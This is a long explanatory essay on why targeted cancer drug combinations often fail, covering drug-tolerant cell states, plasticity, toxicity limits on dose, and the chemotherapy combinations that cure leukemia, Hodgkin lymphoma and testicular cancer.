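Suppose one cell in 10,000 is in a state that tolerates every drug a patient receives. A tumor of a billion cells then contains 100,000 such cells, and they will survive whether the patient receives two drugs or five.

The table assumes that one in 10,000 of the remaining cells resists each drug independently. The expected number of survivors among N cells is

N × (q + rᵏ)

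where q is the fraction in the tolerant state, r is the fraction resistant to each drug, and k is the number of drugs.

| Drugs | Survivors if all resistance is independent | Survivors if one cell in 10,000 also tolerates everything |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Two | 10 | 100,010 |
| Three | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| Five | 0.00000000001 | 100,000 |

The second drug halves the number of survivors, and the others barely reduce it further. A mutation that causes cross-resistance has a similar effect, but a tolerant state can be far more common, and new cells keep entering it. If cells leave the state after a week on average, as Shaffer's experiment suggests, about 14,000 cells in a billion must enter it each day to keep the fraction at one in 10,000. By Bozic's figures, only about seven cells a day would acquire a new mutation against a particular drug. Killing every tolerant cell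 once would therefore achieve little if the ordinary cells survived to replace them.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that one cell state tolerates every drug. The barcoding study *Pre-existing cell states predict resistance to multiple treatments* offers a test of that assumption. It used six treatments: dabrafenib, trametinib, two chemotherapy drugs, acidity and a chemical that mimics lack of oxygen. For each treatment, the researchers identified the 500 to 1,000 most resistant clones. Every pair of treatments shared more of these clones than expected by chance, and 11 clones were among the most resistant to all six.

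Across the 17,593 clones in the analysis, independent resistance would make even one such clone very unlikely. With 1,000 clones in each group, the expected number would be

17,593 × (1,000 ÷ 17,593)⁶ ≈ 0.0006

Starting size may explain part of the overlap, because a clone with more cells has more chances to survive any treatment. In a second experiment, starting size was strongly related to survival under acidity and the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, but had little to do with survival under dabrafenib or trametinib. The researchers also gave each treatment separately, to different members of each clone. A clone that survived all six may have included some cells that could withstand one treatment and some that could withstand another, but none that could withstand them all at once.

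The same study found a limit to this broad tolerance. Cells with a lot of CD44, a protein on the cell surface, survived dabrafenib, trametinib and the chemical that mimics lack of oxygen better than cells with little CD44, but they survived doxorubicin less well. A combination could in principle exploit this difference if doctors found a drug that kills the tolerant cells and is safe to give with the others. Blocking CD44 did not consistently make the cells more sensitive to dabrafenib, so the protein may mark the tolerant state without causing it.

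### When the drug creates the tolerant cells

Treatment can also push ordinary cells into a drug-tolerant state. *Adaptive resistance of melanoma cells to RAF inhibition*, a 2017 study, filmed melanoma cells during their first few days in vemurafenib. Some died, some stopped dividing, and some began to divide slowly while losing features of pigment cells. After nine days without the drug, the slowly dividing cells had produced a new population that responded to it in the same three ways.

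Russo, Pompei and colleagues (2022), in *A modified fluctuation-test framework characterizes the population dynamics and mutation rate*, measured this process in two colorectal cancer lines. One line received cetuximab, and the other received cetuximab with dabrafenib. Most cells died within days, but a small group (often called persister cells) remained for weeks. The researchers described the two groups with a pair of equations, which in simplified form are

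daily change in sensitive cells = −(k + λ) × sensitive cells

daily change in tolerant cells = λ × sensitive cells − d × tolerant cells

Here k is the net rate at which the drug kills sensitive cells, λ is the rate at which they switch to the tolerant state, and d is the slow death rate of tolerant cells. Each sensitive cell is in a race between dying and switching. The share that switches in time is

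λ ÷ (k + λ)

Suppose that with one drug, sensitive cells die at a net rate of 0.5 a day and become tolerant at a rate of 0.005 a day. This table applies the formula to a billion-cell tumor with no tolerant cells at the start.

| Treatment | Net death rate per day | Switching rate per day | Cells that become tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 0.5 | 0.005 | 9.9 million |
| Two drugs, with killing twice as fast | 1.0 | 0.005 | 5.0 million |
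| Two drugs, with killing and switching twice as fast | 1.0 | 0.01 | 9.9 million |

If the surviving fractions multiplied, two such drugs would leave about 100,000 cells, but here the second drug at most halves the number of survivors. The bottom row is plausible because a higher dose made cells both die faster and switch faster in one of the two colorectal lines.

Russo and colleagues concluded that treatment had created most of the tolerant cells. Their equations fitted the growth curves best when they assumed no tolerant cells at the start. The number of survivors also varied little among more than 400 small cultures. This is weaker evidence, because cells that drift in and out of a tolerant state before treatment would also leave similar numbers of survivors in each culture, as they did in Shaffer's experiment.

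Cancers may differ in how many of their cells can make the switch. In an abstract from the Lorne Cancer Conference (2026), researchers grew barcoded human lung cancer cells as tumors in mice and treated them with the ALK inhibitor lorlatinib or the KRAS inhibitor sotorasib. The small tumors that remained contained almost as many clones as untreated ones, so apparently any clone could become tolerant. In melanoma, by contrast, only a few cells were ready to survive.

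Both patterns can occur with the same drug. In *Longitudinal single-cell RNA sequencing of patient-derived primary cells*, a 2018 study of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, treatment of one patient's cells favored a type that was already present. In another patient's cells, a type that the researchers had not seen before treatment appeared within two weeks.

### More mutations during treatment

Surviving cells may also mutate faster. *Adaptive mutability of colorectal cancers in response to targeted therapies* (Russo, Crisafulli and colleagues, 2019) reported that colorectal cancer cells treated with EGFR and BRAF inhibitors made less of several proteins that repair DNA and more of certain enzymes that copy DNA inaccurately. Bacteria under stress from antibiotics respond similarly. When the researchers removed the drugs, DNA repair returned to normal and the surviving cells became sensitive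 to the drugs again.

The team grew six patient tumors in mice and treated them with cetuximab. They found less of the repair proteins in parts of all six. They saw the same in tumor samples from two patients who were responding to panitumumab and chemotherapy. The chemotherapy probably doesn't explain the lower levels in these patients, because one of its drugs, oxaliplatin, increased DNA repair proteins in laboratory cells.

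In the 2022 experiment, Russo and colleagues estimated how much faster the survivors mutate. They grew each of the two cell lines in 1,920 wells, with about 20,000 cells per well, and treated them continuously. Colonies that appeared within four weeks probably came from mutants that existed before treatment. Other colonies appeared only after ten weeks or more, in wells where tolerant cells had survived. From the number of wells with late colonies, they calculated that tolerant cells became resistant at 7 to 50 times the daily rate of untreated cells. They estimate that without this increase, a typical well would have taken at least 100 weeks to produce a resistant colony.

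The effect on a whole tumor depends on how many cells survive. If 1 percent of the cells become tolerant and mutate 50 times as fast, they produce half as many new mutants a day as the entire tumor did before treatment. If they mutate 7 times as fast, they produce 7 percent as many.

It is still unclear how much this matters in patients. In the 2019 study, the total number of mutations barely rose in cells that had survived treatment. That count may be insensitive, because permanently disabling a DNA repair gene barely changed it either. Short repeated stretches of DNA, which are especially prone to copying errors, did change in length. But the 2022 paper cites another group's conclusion that the effect on protein-coding genes is small. The 7- to 50-fold figure measures how often cells became resistant, which can happen through extra gene copies as well as changes to single DNA letters.

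### Changes of cell type

The slowest form of plasticity can make a targeted drug ineffective by changing the cancer into a different type. Some lung cancers with an EGFR mutation return after treatment as small cell lung cancer, a fast-growing neuroendocrine cancer, meaning that its cells have features of hormone-producing nerve cells. The cells usually still carry the EGFR mutation but no longer depend on EGFR, so another EGFR inhibitor does little. Doctors generally switch to the chemotherapy they use for other small cell cancers.

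Prostate cancer can change in much the same way. Most prostate cancers depend on male hormones, and drugs that block those hormones can control them for years. Some then return as neuroendocrine cancers that make little or none of the hormone receptor. In both organs, the change is most common in tumors that have lost the protective genes TP53 and RB1, so mutations may make the change possible even if they don't directly cause it.

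In *How cancer arises* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank reviews mouse experiments that support that idea. In one study, a KRAS mutation allowed lung cells to shift among several related types. Loss of TP53 then widened the range, and some cells began to use genes typical of the placenta, cartilage and kidney. The same 12 cell types recurred in different mice, which suggests that the cells were reusing programs from normal development.

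Melanoma cells can become more like the embryonic cells they descend from, and those that do are harder to kill with targeted drugs. These embryonic cells, called the neural crest, migrate through the body and give rise to many tissues, including pigment cells. The review *Contribution of Epithelial Plasticity to Therapy Resistance* describes a study that found neural crest programs in the melanoma cells left after treatment and identified these programs as key drivers of resistance.

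### Is plasticity enough to cause a relapse?

A cell that survives a drug can cause a relapse only if it or its descendants grow while the patient is still taking the drug. Researchers disagree about whether cells can do this through plasticity alone or usually need a later mutation.

Frank proposes that plasticity often comes first and that later changes make its results permanent. In his melanoma example, cells switch between a pigment-cell state and a neural crest state. Treatment favors the neural crest state, and then mutations that keep cells there spread. He compares this with spadefoot toads, whose tadpoles can grow larger jaws and become carnivores when shrimp are plentiful. In some populations, the tadpoles now become carnivores whatever they eat. Frank calls the evidence suggestive but says nobody has proved the idea for cancer or for evolution in general.

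The colorectal experiments fit this sequence. Only 0.2 to 2.5 percent of the tolerant cells were copying their DNA, and the population was slowly shrinking. The late colonies that Russo and colleagues analyzed had acquired mutations or extra gene copies in the RAS–MEK pathway. Tolerance had kept the cells alive long enough to acquire these changes. Hata's lung cancer cells had similarly survived gefitinib first and acquired T790M later.

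Melanoma provides better evidence that cells can grow without a new mutation. Shaffer's colonies became stably resistant with no new mutations in the genes the researchers checked, and Goyal found no shared genetic cause using whole-genome sequencing. *Cycling cancer persister cells arise from lineages with distinct programs* (Oren, 2021) also reports that a rare group of tolerant cells can start dividing again during constant treatment through non-genetic means.

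But those experiments lasted weeks or months in a laboratory. In patients, most melanomas that relapsed on BRAF and MEK inhibitors had genetic changes that could reactivate the pathway. Some of those mutant cells may have existed before treatment and survived it without first entering a tolerant state. Shaffer's team suggests that a temporary state could keep cells alive until a mutation drives the relapse.

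The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Frank counts lasting epigenetic changes, which alter how a cell uses its genes without altering their sequence, among the changes that can make a state permanent. Shaffer's four weeks of reprogramming would qualify. *Dissecting Mechanisms of Melanoma Resistance to BRAF and MEK Inhibitors* (Hartman, Sztiller-Sikorska and colleagues, 2020) reports both genetic and nongenetic changes in resistant melanoma lines, most of them specific to one line or one drug. It also reports that several changes that other researchers had linked to acquired resistance appear immediately in response to treatment. Finding such a change in a relapsed tumor therefore doesn't prove that it caused the relapse.

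### Treatments aimed at tolerant cells

If some resistance is reversible, a patient might benefit from stopping a drug and taking it again later. The 2018 review *Cell death-based treatments of melanoma* describes a trial in which some patients whose melanomas had become resistant to BRAF and MEK inhibitors responded to dabrafenib and trametinib after a break. Their cancer cells may have returned to a sensitive state. Alternatively, sensitive cells may have outgrown resistant ones during the break, without any cell changing its behavior.

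Planned breaks before resistance appears have been less successful. Shaffer's team had suggested that short periods of treatment might end before cells became permanently resistant. SWOG S1320, a randomized trial published in 2020, tested breaks in 206 melanoma patients whose cancers had not progressed during eight weeks on dabrafenib and trametinib. One group continued treatment, while the other repeatedly stopped for three weeks and resumed for five. Median progression-free survival after those eight weeks was 9.0 months with continuous treatment and 5.5 months with breaks. Similarly, in Goyal's laboratory experiments, interrupted treatment produced more resistant cells than continuous treatment.

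Another approach is to add a drug that keeps cells from becoming tolerant or keeps tolerant cells from mutating. The evidence comes mainly from the laboratory. In *Adaptive resistance of melanoma cells to RAF inhibition*, BET inhibitors, which change how cells use their genes, appeared to block the slow-dividing state and made melanomas in mice more sensitive to vemurafenib. Russo and colleagues blocked REV1, an error-prone DNA-copying enzyme, and delayed or prevented resistance in three colorectal cancer lines, though they ran the experiment only once for each line.

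Drugs that change how cells use their genes can also increase resistance. More melanoma clones became resistant to vemurafenib when Goyal and colleagues first treated the cells with pinometostat, which blocks an enzyme that modifies the proteins around DNA.

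## Toxicity and the limits on dose

Bozic's model assumes that a cell dies if it is sensitive to at least one of the drugs. In a patient, this holds only if each drug reaches a dose high enough to kill sensitive cells by itself. Side effects often prevent that, because healthy cells use most of the same proteins as cancer cells. MEK and PI3K help maintain the skin and the lining of the gut, for example, so drugs that block either one can cause rashes and diarrhea. PI3K also helps the body respond to insulin, so blocking it can raise blood sugar.

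Pharmacologists describe the margin between an effective dose and a harmful one with a ratio, the therapeutic index:

therapeutic index = highest tolerable dose ÷ lowest effective dose

A drug that works at 100 mg and is tolerable up to 400 mg has a therapeutic index of 4. Unlike HIV drugs, many cancer drugs have a low therapeutic index. The 2024 review *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* lists several, including regorafenib and niraparib, whose approved dose was the highest that patients tolerated or researchers tested in the first trial.

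Combining two drugs can use up the margin of both. Suppose they cause the same side effect, in proportion to their doses. Patients can then tolerate a pair of doses only if

(dose of A ÷ highest tolerable dose of A) + (dose of B ÷ highest tolerable dose of B) ≤ 1

If two drugs cause the same side effects and those effects add up, patients could take half the highest tolerable dose of each, or three-quarters of one and a quarter of the other. If each drug needs 70 percent of its highest tolerable dose to work, no pair of doses is both tolerable and effective. If the side effects are unrelated, patients may be able to take both drugs at full dose.

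### What halving the doses can do

Suppose a full dose of either drug gives twice the concentration that kills half of the sensitive cells, and the dose-response curve has a slope of 3. One sensitive cell in nine then survives a full dose (1 ÷ (1 + 2³)), and one in two survives half a dose (1 ÷ (1 + 1³)), by the formula that Hill and colleagues used for HIV drugs. The table assumes that the drugs act independently.

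| Treatment | Share of sensitive cells that survive | Share of cells resistant to A that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose of A | 1/9 | all |
| Full dose of B | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Full doses of both | 1/81 | 1/9 |
| Half doses of both | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In a tumor of a billion cells, combining half doses of the two drugs is worse than giving a full dose of either one alone, because it leaves 250 million sensitive cells instead of about 111 million.

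The effect on resistant cells is more serious. Suppose the survivors triple in number before the next dose. Cells resistant to A then fall to a third of their number with each full dose of B, but increase by 50 percent with each half dose. The same happens to cells resistant to B when the dose of A is halved. A billion-cell tumor in Bozic's model usually has no cells that resist both drugs, but it has about 25,000 that resist one or the other, and all of these can multiply at half doses.

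This problem disappears if a full dose gives a concentration far above the one that kills half of the cells. If it gave 100 times that concentration, only one cell in 125,000 would survive half a dose. With this curve, half doses of two drugs kill more of the sensitive cells than a full dose of one drug if a full dose gives more than about 3.6 times that concentration.

### MEK inhibitors with PI3K or AKT inhibitors

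The clearest examples of this problem come from trials that combined a MEK inhibitor with a drug against PI3K or AKT. The reasoning for these trials was strong, because blocking either pathway tends to activate the other, and blocking both had worked better than blocking one in laboratory cells and mice.

Early results in patients were also encouraging. At a 2011 cancer conference, Johanna Bendell reported on the first 30 patients to receive one schedule of the MEK inhibitor cobimetinib and the PI3K inhibitor pictilisib. Most side effects were mild, and she said her team was pleased to find the combination safe, according to MDedge's *Anti-MEK-PI3K Drug Combination Reduces Lesions in Solid Tumors*. The Institute of Medicine workshop report described a MEK–PI3K combination as generally well tolerated. But Bendell's team was still raising the doses. In *Alternative dosing of dual PI3K and MEK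 inhibition in cancer therapy*, Jokinen, Laurila and Koivunen (2012) pointed out that nobody yet knew whether patients could tolerate enough of both drugs to suppress both targets.

Patients could not take most of these combinations with both drugs at full dose. The table compares the highest tolerable or recommended dose of each PI3K or AKT inhibitor alone with the dose that patients could take alongside a MEK inhibitor.

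| MEK inhibitor + partner | Partner's dose alone | Partner's dose in combination | Patients whose tumors shrank substantially |
|---|---|---|---|
| cobimetinib + pictilisib | 330 mg a day | 100 mg a day | 2 of 177 |
| pimasertib + voxtalisib | 90 mg a day | 70 mg a day | 6 of 110 |
| trametinib + buparlisib | 100 mg a day | 60 mg a day | 7 of 113 |
| selumetinib + MK-2206 | 60 mg every other day | 135 mg once a week | 1 of 55 |

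The single-drug doses of pictilisib and buparlisib come from *Targeting PI3K in cancer*. The 100 mg dose of pictilisib is from a trial schedule in which patients took pictilisib and cobimetinib daily for three weeks out of four. Genentech ended that trial without finding a dose and schedule worth taking further, according to the registry entry *Safety, Tolerability and Pharmacokinetics of Cobimetinib in Combination With Pictilisib*.

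In *A phase Ib dose-escalation and expansion study of the oral MEK inhibitor*, Schram, Gandhi and colleagues (2018) tested pimasertib with voxtalisib, which blocks both PI3K and mTOR. They raised the doses in small groups of patients and watched for severe side effects during the first 21 days. The maximum daily doses were 90 mg of pimasertib and 70 mg of voxtalisib, but they chose a lower dose of pimasertib, 60 mg, for the rest of the trial. Even so, 73 percent of patients at the chosen doses had to interrupt treatment, and 26 percent stopped because of side effects. About a third of all patients in the trial had eye problems, mostly small detachments of the retina, which were reversible.

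Three weeks was too short to show how patients would tolerate months of nausea, diarrhea and fatigue. According to *Combination Therapy Approach to Overcome the Resistance to PI3K Pathway Inhibitors*, a later trial of the same pair in ovarian cancer ended early because about 25 percent of patients stopped treatment, compared with the 10 percent researchers had expected. Yet severe side effects were about as common with pimasertib alone (84 percent) as with both drugs (81 percent). Counting severe side effects can therefore miss much of the burden on patients.

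*Effect of Selumetinib and MK-2206 vs Oxaliplatin and Fluorouracil* (Chung, McDonough and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial that compared selumetinib plus MK-2206, an AKT inhibitor, with chemotherapy. The trial analyzed 120 patients whose pancreatic cancer had progressed after earlier treatment. Because selumetinib and MK-2206 both cause rashes and mouth sores, patients on the combination took half the usual daily dose of selumetinib and about a third less MK-2206 per week than they could have taken on its own.

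| | Selumetinib + MK-2206 | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Severe side effects | 67% | 37% |
| Dose changed or delayed in the first four weeks | 45% | 10% |
| Stopped because of side effects | 22% | 10% |
| Median overall survival | 3.9 months | 6.7 months |

The difference in survival could be due to chance. But patients on the targeted drugs progressed or died at a 61 percent higher rate than those on chemotherapy, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

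Trametinib with buparlisib produced the best results, nearly all of them in ovarian cancer. Tumors shrank substantially in 6 of 21 patients with ovarian cancer but in only 1 of 92 with other cancers. Treatment caused severe side effects in 65 percent of all patients. Buparlisib may have contributed little even to the ovarian result. In other trials, trametinib alone shrank tumors in 50 percent of patients with a slow-growing type of ovarian cancer that had a KRAS mutation, and binimetinib alone did so in 44 percent. The patients differed between trials, so this comparison is rough.

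### Were the doses too low?

Chung and colleagues think low doses were a major reason their trial failed. They cite a study of the same two drugs in colorectal cancer, in which researchers took tumor samples before and during treatment. Laboratory work had suggested that the drugs needed to reduce both signals by at least 70 percent. The drugs didn't achieve this at the first doses or at higher doses like those in the pancreatic trial, and none of the 21 patients responded.

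Other evidence suggests that higher doses would not have been enough. In the cobimetinib and pictilisib trial, very few tumors shrank even though biological measurements showed that the drugs had blocked both pathways. Schram's team found almost complete suppression of both signals in one patient at the chosen doses, but they measured it in blood cells, which drugs reach more easily than tumors. They concluded that there was little or no margin between effective and harmful doses, since the drugs block the normal proteins as well as the mutated ones. Results in mice may have been misleading because mice tolerate MEK inhibitors better than people do.

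A combination can also fail at doses patients tolerate. *A phase Ia study of the MEK1/2 inhibitor PD-0325901* (2025) reports that patients tolerated this drug with the MET inhibitor crizotinib at doses high enough to be active. No tumor shrank substantially in any of the 25 patients, and the best result was stable disease in seven.

Not every drug needs to be given at its highest tolerable dose. Some leukemia drugs fully occupy their target, an enzyme called BTK, at lower doses, and *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* reports that many studies found no worse results when doctors reduced the dose of one of them, ibrutinib. For targeted drugs in general, the evidence conflicts. One analysis of 24 early trials found that patients on lower doses did no worse, while another of 55 trials found better tumor responses and survival at higher doses. Early trials usually don't assign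 doses at random, so neither analysis can settle whether higher doses work better.

### How often combinations reach full doses

The MEK and PI3K trials are an extreme case. *Dosing de novo combinations of two targeted drugs* (Liu, Nikanjam and Kurzrock, 2016) reviewed 144 trials published between 2010 and 2013, with 8,568 patients and 95 pairs of targeted drugs. In 51 percent of the trials, patients could take both drugs at the full single-drug dose.

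Both drugs reached full dose in all nine trials that combined two antibodies, in 65 percent of those that combined an antibody with a small molecule, and in only 37 percent of those that combined two small molecules. Kinase inhibitors, which are small molecules, enter cells throughout the body and often block several proteins besides their main target, while an antibody usually binds to only one protein.

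If each drug's dose is expressed as a percentage of its full dose, two drugs taken in full total 200 percent. The total was only 60 percent in some trials that combined bevacizumab, which blocks a signal for blood vessel growth, with a second drug against the same signal. Drugs that block mTOR were also hard to tolerate in combination. Patients could take only a quarter of the usual dose of everolimus, one of these drugs, with full doses of sorafenib or imatinib.

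These figures probably make combinations look easier to tolerate than they are. Liu and colleagues note that researchers may never have published some trials with severe toxicity. A recommended dose also doesn't show how much patients kept taking, as Schram's trial illustrates.

Doctors often start with low doses when nobody has tested a combination before. In *Molecular profiling of advanced malignancies guides first-line N-of-1 treatments*, a study that matched drugs to each patient's mutations, new two-drug combinations generally began at about 50 percent of the usual dose of each drug and three-drug combinations at about 33 percent. Doctors then raised the doses if patients tolerated them. Adding a third drug may therefore mean lower doses of the first two, at least at the beginning.

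### When the second drug relieves side effects

BRAF and MEK inhibitors are an exception, because adding the MEK inhibitor reduces one side effect of the BRAF inhibitor. In healthy cells, which have normal BRAF, a BRAF inhibitor can strengthen the growth signal by activating the unblocked member of a RAF pair. In skin cells that already carry a RAS mutation, this can cause squamous cell carcinoma, a second skin cancer that surgeons can usually remove. A MEK inhibitor blocks the extra signal further down the pathway.

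In the COMBI-v trial, 18 percent of patients on vemurafenib developed cutaneous squamous-cell carcinoma or a similar skin growth, compared with 1 percent on dabrafenib plus trametinib. Part of the difference may come from the BRAF inhibitors themselves, since vemurafenib causes more of these growths than dabrafenib does. Adding a second drug can also let patients tolerate a higher dose of the first, as binimetinib did for encorafenib in COLUMBUS.

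Dabrafenib plus trametinib causes fever more often than either drug alone. But patients in the COMBI trials started on the full single-drug dose of each, and most still relapsed, so reduced doses can't be the main reason that this combination fails.

### Ways to widen the margin

The simplest approach is to look for the best pair of doses rather than the highest tolerable pair. Even this is difficult because researchers can't always rank dose pairs by toxicity. A high dose of drug A with a low dose of drug B may be more or less harmful than the reverse, and early trials are too small to test every pair. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (2026) found 99 papers proposing new methods for finding combination doses. About 65 percent of the methods still aim for the maximum tolerated dose, while 35 percent look for the dose with the best biological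 effect.

Another approach is intermittent dosing, which gives healthy cells breaks from treatment to recover. Intermittent cobimetinib and pictilisib worked well in mice, but patients tolerated the combination poorly and their tumors responded little, according to *Onco-immunomodulatory properties of pharmacological interference with RAS-RAF-MEK-ERK pathway hyperactivation*. One intermittent schedule did allow 180 mg of pictilisib on treatment days instead of 100 mg.

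Breaks have not helped in melanoma either. *Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma* reports a randomized trial of vemurafenib and cobimetinib in 70 patients. Median progression-free survival was 16.2 months on the standard schedule and 6.9 months with longer breaks. The trial was too small to rule out chance, but the result agrees with the larger SWOG trial of dabrafenib and trametinib. The longer breaks didn't reduce toxicity much, as about 40 percent of patients had severe side effects, compared with 43 percent on the standard schedule.

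Drugs that bind only the mutated protein have done better. Sotorasib attaches to a part of KRAS G12C that normal KRAS lacks, so it can block the mutated protein in cancer cells without blocking KRAS in healthy ones. In CodeBreaK 300, a randomized trial published in 2023, patients with colorectal cancer took panitumumab with either 960 mg or 240 mg of sotorasib a day. Tumors shrank substantially in 26 percent of patients on the higher dose and 6 percent on the lower one. Median progression-free survival was 5.6 months on the higher dose, 3.9 months on the lower one, and 2.2 months on standard treatment. The full dose helped, but it did not prevent resistance for long.

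A drug that is only partly selective can also widen the margin between an effective dose and a toxic one. Inavolisib blocks one form of PI3K and causes cancer cells to break down its mutated version. In INAVO120, a trial in breast cancers with a PI3K mutation, patients took it with palbociclib, which blocks cell division, and the hormone drug fulvestrant. In the final results in 2025, median survival was 34.0 months with inavolisib and 27.0 months without it. High blood sugar was common because the drug also blocks normal PI3K, but only about 7 percent of patients stopped taking it because of side effects.

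Antibody-drug conjugates use an antibody to carry chemotherapy to cells with a particular surface protein. Trastuzumab deruxtecan, for example, targets HER2, a growth receptor that some breast cancers make in large amounts. In DESTINY-Breast09, a trial reported in 2025, median progression-free survival was 40.7 months with this conjugate and pertuzumab, another antibody against HER2. Patients on standard treatment, which combined ordinary chemotherapy with two HER2 antibodies, had a median of 26.9 months. But some of the conjugate's chemotherapy reaches healthy tissue. Lung inflammation affected about 12 percent of patients on the conjugate and pertuzumab, compared with 1 percent on standard treatment, and two patients died of it.

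## Cancers that combinations do cure

Drug combinations cure several advanced cancers. Most of these combinations are built from chemotherapy and are at least as toxic as the targeted pairs that fail in melanoma. If large cell numbers, shared resistance, low doses and plasticity explain the failures in melanoma, the curable cancers should lack at least some of these problems.

The best evidence that a treatment has cured patients, rather than given them a long remission, is that relapses become rare several years after patients stop taking it. If relapses keep occurring at a steady rate, the treatment has probably only delayed them.

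### Childhood leukemia

Acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL) is a fast-growing cancer of immature white blood cells. About 98 percent of children with ALL go into remission, and about 85 percent stay free of relapse and other serious events in the long term, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Childhood Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Treatment (PDQ®)*. Treatment usually lasts two years or more and includes vincristine, a steroid, asparaginase, methotrexate and 6-mercaptopurine.

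Many children who took the four-drug VAMP regimen in the 1960s relapsed in the brain, which most of the drugs barely reached. Donald Pinkel then designed "Total Therapy", which used more drugs and also treated the brain. Pomeroy and colleagues report that successive versions raised ten-year survival from about 10 percent to over 90 percent.

Frei and Freireich's estimate of 10¹² leukemia cells is higher than the count for any of the 22 solid tumor patients in Bozic's study, so a low cell count doesn't explain why these children were cured. The difference is in how many cells the drugs kill. Oncologists measure this in log-kills. Each log-kill is a tenfold reduction, so eliminating 10¹² cells takes about 12 log-kills.

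In early trials, a single drug typically achieved about two log-kills, with a standard deviation of about two between patients. A child's response to one drug was also only weakly related to their response to another. Pomeroy and colleagues used these figures to simulate patients, adding up the log-kills from each drug. The table gives a rough version of their calculation, which assumes that the variation between patients follows a bell curve.

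| Number of drugs | Patients in complete remission (more than 3 log-kills) | Patients cured (at least 12 log-kills) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | almost none |
| Two | 64% | 0.2% |
| Four | 89% | 16% |
| Six | 97% | 50% |
| Eight | 99% | 76% |

Two drugs should produce many remissions but almost no cures, which is what doctors saw. The full simulation closely matched remission and cure rates from 1948 to 1988. But Pomeroy and colleagues built it decades after those trials, and it leaves out brain treatment and the phases in which children take the drugs. Frei and Freireich's forecast that four drugs would cure some children is better evidence, because they made it in advance.

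Recent trials have added blinatumomab, a drug that works differently from chemotherapy. It attaches to CD19, a protein on the leukemia cells, and to immune cells called T cells, which then kill the leukemia cells. *Blinatumomab in Standard-Risk B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia in Children* (2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,440 children to chemotherapy with or without the drug. The difference between the groups was so large at the first interim analysis that the trial's monitors recommended ending randomization early. After four years, 4.4 percent of children who received blinatumomab had relapsed, compared with 12.6 percent of those on chemotherapy alone, according to AJMC's *Blinatumomab Boosts Survival in Pediatric ALL, but Faces Delivery Hurdles* (2025). Relapses confined to the brain and spinal cord did not decrease, so the drug may not reach enough of the leukemia cells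 there.

Another trial replaced two intensive blocks of chemotherapy with blinatumomab in 709 children with high-risk disease. After four years, 83 percent of those given blinatumomab were alive without relapse or another serious event, compared with 70.3 percent of those given the chemotherapy blocks (Conroy 2026, *Blinatumomab Substitution Improves EFS in Pediatric High-Risk B-ALL*). Infections during this phase affected 23.9 percent of patients on blinatumomab and 69.4 percent on chemotherapy. A drug that kills cells in a different way and has different side effects can therefore do more than another round of similar drugs.

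Blinatumomab also kills healthy B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, because they carry CD19 too. Patients can live without B cells for months, especially if doctors replace the missing antibodies. This approach is much harder to use against colorectal cancer, because a drug that destroyed every cell in the lining of the gut would kill the patient.

Outcomes still depend on the biology of the leukemia. *CD33 expression combined with D15-MRD positivity identifies poor prognosis in children* reports on 345 children whose leukemia had the ETV6::RUNX1 gene fusion, 93.9 percent of whom were free of relapse and other serious events at ten years. For some other subgroups, the National Cancer Institute puts the long-term figure at 50 percent or lower.

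### Hodgkin lymphoma and testicular cancer

Hodgkin lymphoma is a cancer of B cells that usually begins in the lymph nodes. The HD21 trial, published in 2024, compared two drug combinations in patients with advanced disease. After four years, 94.3 percent of patients on the six-drug regimen BrECADD were alive without progression, compared with 90.9 percent on an older seven-drug regimen. Patients finished treatment within months, and most relapses of Hodgkin lymphoma occur in the first few years, so the great majority are probably cured.

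Hodgkin lymphoma may be easier to cure because its tumors contain few cancer cells. Cancer cells often make up only about 1 percent of a Hodgkin tumor, and the rest are mostly immune cells that they attract. A 100-gram tumor might therefore contain a billion cancer cells instead of 100 billion. Dose also seems to matter. *Is it time for a new paradigm for systemic cancer treatment?* reports that patients who received lower doses had lower cure rates. But doctors may have given lower doses to frailer patients, which would exaggerate the effect of dose.

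Testicular cancer is a solid tumor that doctors can often cure even after it has spread to the lungs or lymph nodes. The standard combination is bleomycin, etoposide and cisplatin. In a large international analysis published in 2021, five-year survival for men with metastatic nonseminoma was 96 percent in the good-risk group, 89 percent in the intermediate group and 67 percent in the poor-risk group. The groups depend partly on where the cancer has spread and on the level of tumor proteins in the blood.

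Cisplatin accounts for much of this success. Doctors rarely cured metastatic testicular cancer until the 1970s, when they added cisplatin to two older drugs. Testicular cancer cells are unusually poor at repairing the DNA damage that cisplatin causes, and most still have a working TP53 gene, which helps damaged cells die. Researchers worked out this explanation after seeing the cures.

A drug that kills enough cells may cure a cancer on its own. Choriocarcinoma, a cancer that usually develops from placental tissue, was the first solid tumor that doctors cured with chemotherapy. Roy Hertz and Min Chiu Li cured it with methotrexate alone (Chabner and Roberts, 2005, *Chemotherapy and the war on cancer*).

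Testicular cancer also complicates the idea that plasticity prevents cures. Its cells resemble those of an early embryo and can turn into many types of tissue. Some become teratoma, a mixture of mature tissues such as cartilage and gut lining. Teratoma survives chemotherapy, but surgeons can usually remove it because it tends to grow slowly and stay in one place. Drug-tolerant melanoma cells are much harder to treat because they can resume growing anywhere in the body.

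### What R-CHOP does to lymphoma cells

The most direct laboratory test of why a combination cures cancer involves diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer of B cells. The combination, R-CHOP, consists of rituximab, an antibody against the B-cell protein CD20, three chemotherapy drugs (cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin and vincristine) and the steroid prednisone. It cures about 60 percent of patients, according to *Preliminary analysis of a multicenter study of Pola-R-CHP in untreated Japanese patients*.

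Palmer and colleagues first looked for synergy. They treated lymphoma cells with each of the ten possible pairs of drugs, at 11 concentrations of each drug. No pair was synergistic. Cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin each made vincristine much less effective, probably because vincristine kills cells as they divide, and the DNA damage from the other two drugs keeps cells from starting to divide.

They then tested all 26 combinations of two or more drugs in three cell lines. To score a combination, they divided the dose of each drug in the mixture by the dose that would have had the same effect alone, then added the results. A total of 1 means the drugs are additive, and a total below 0.5 usually counts as synergy. For all five drugs together, the totals were 0.8, 1.1 and 1.7.

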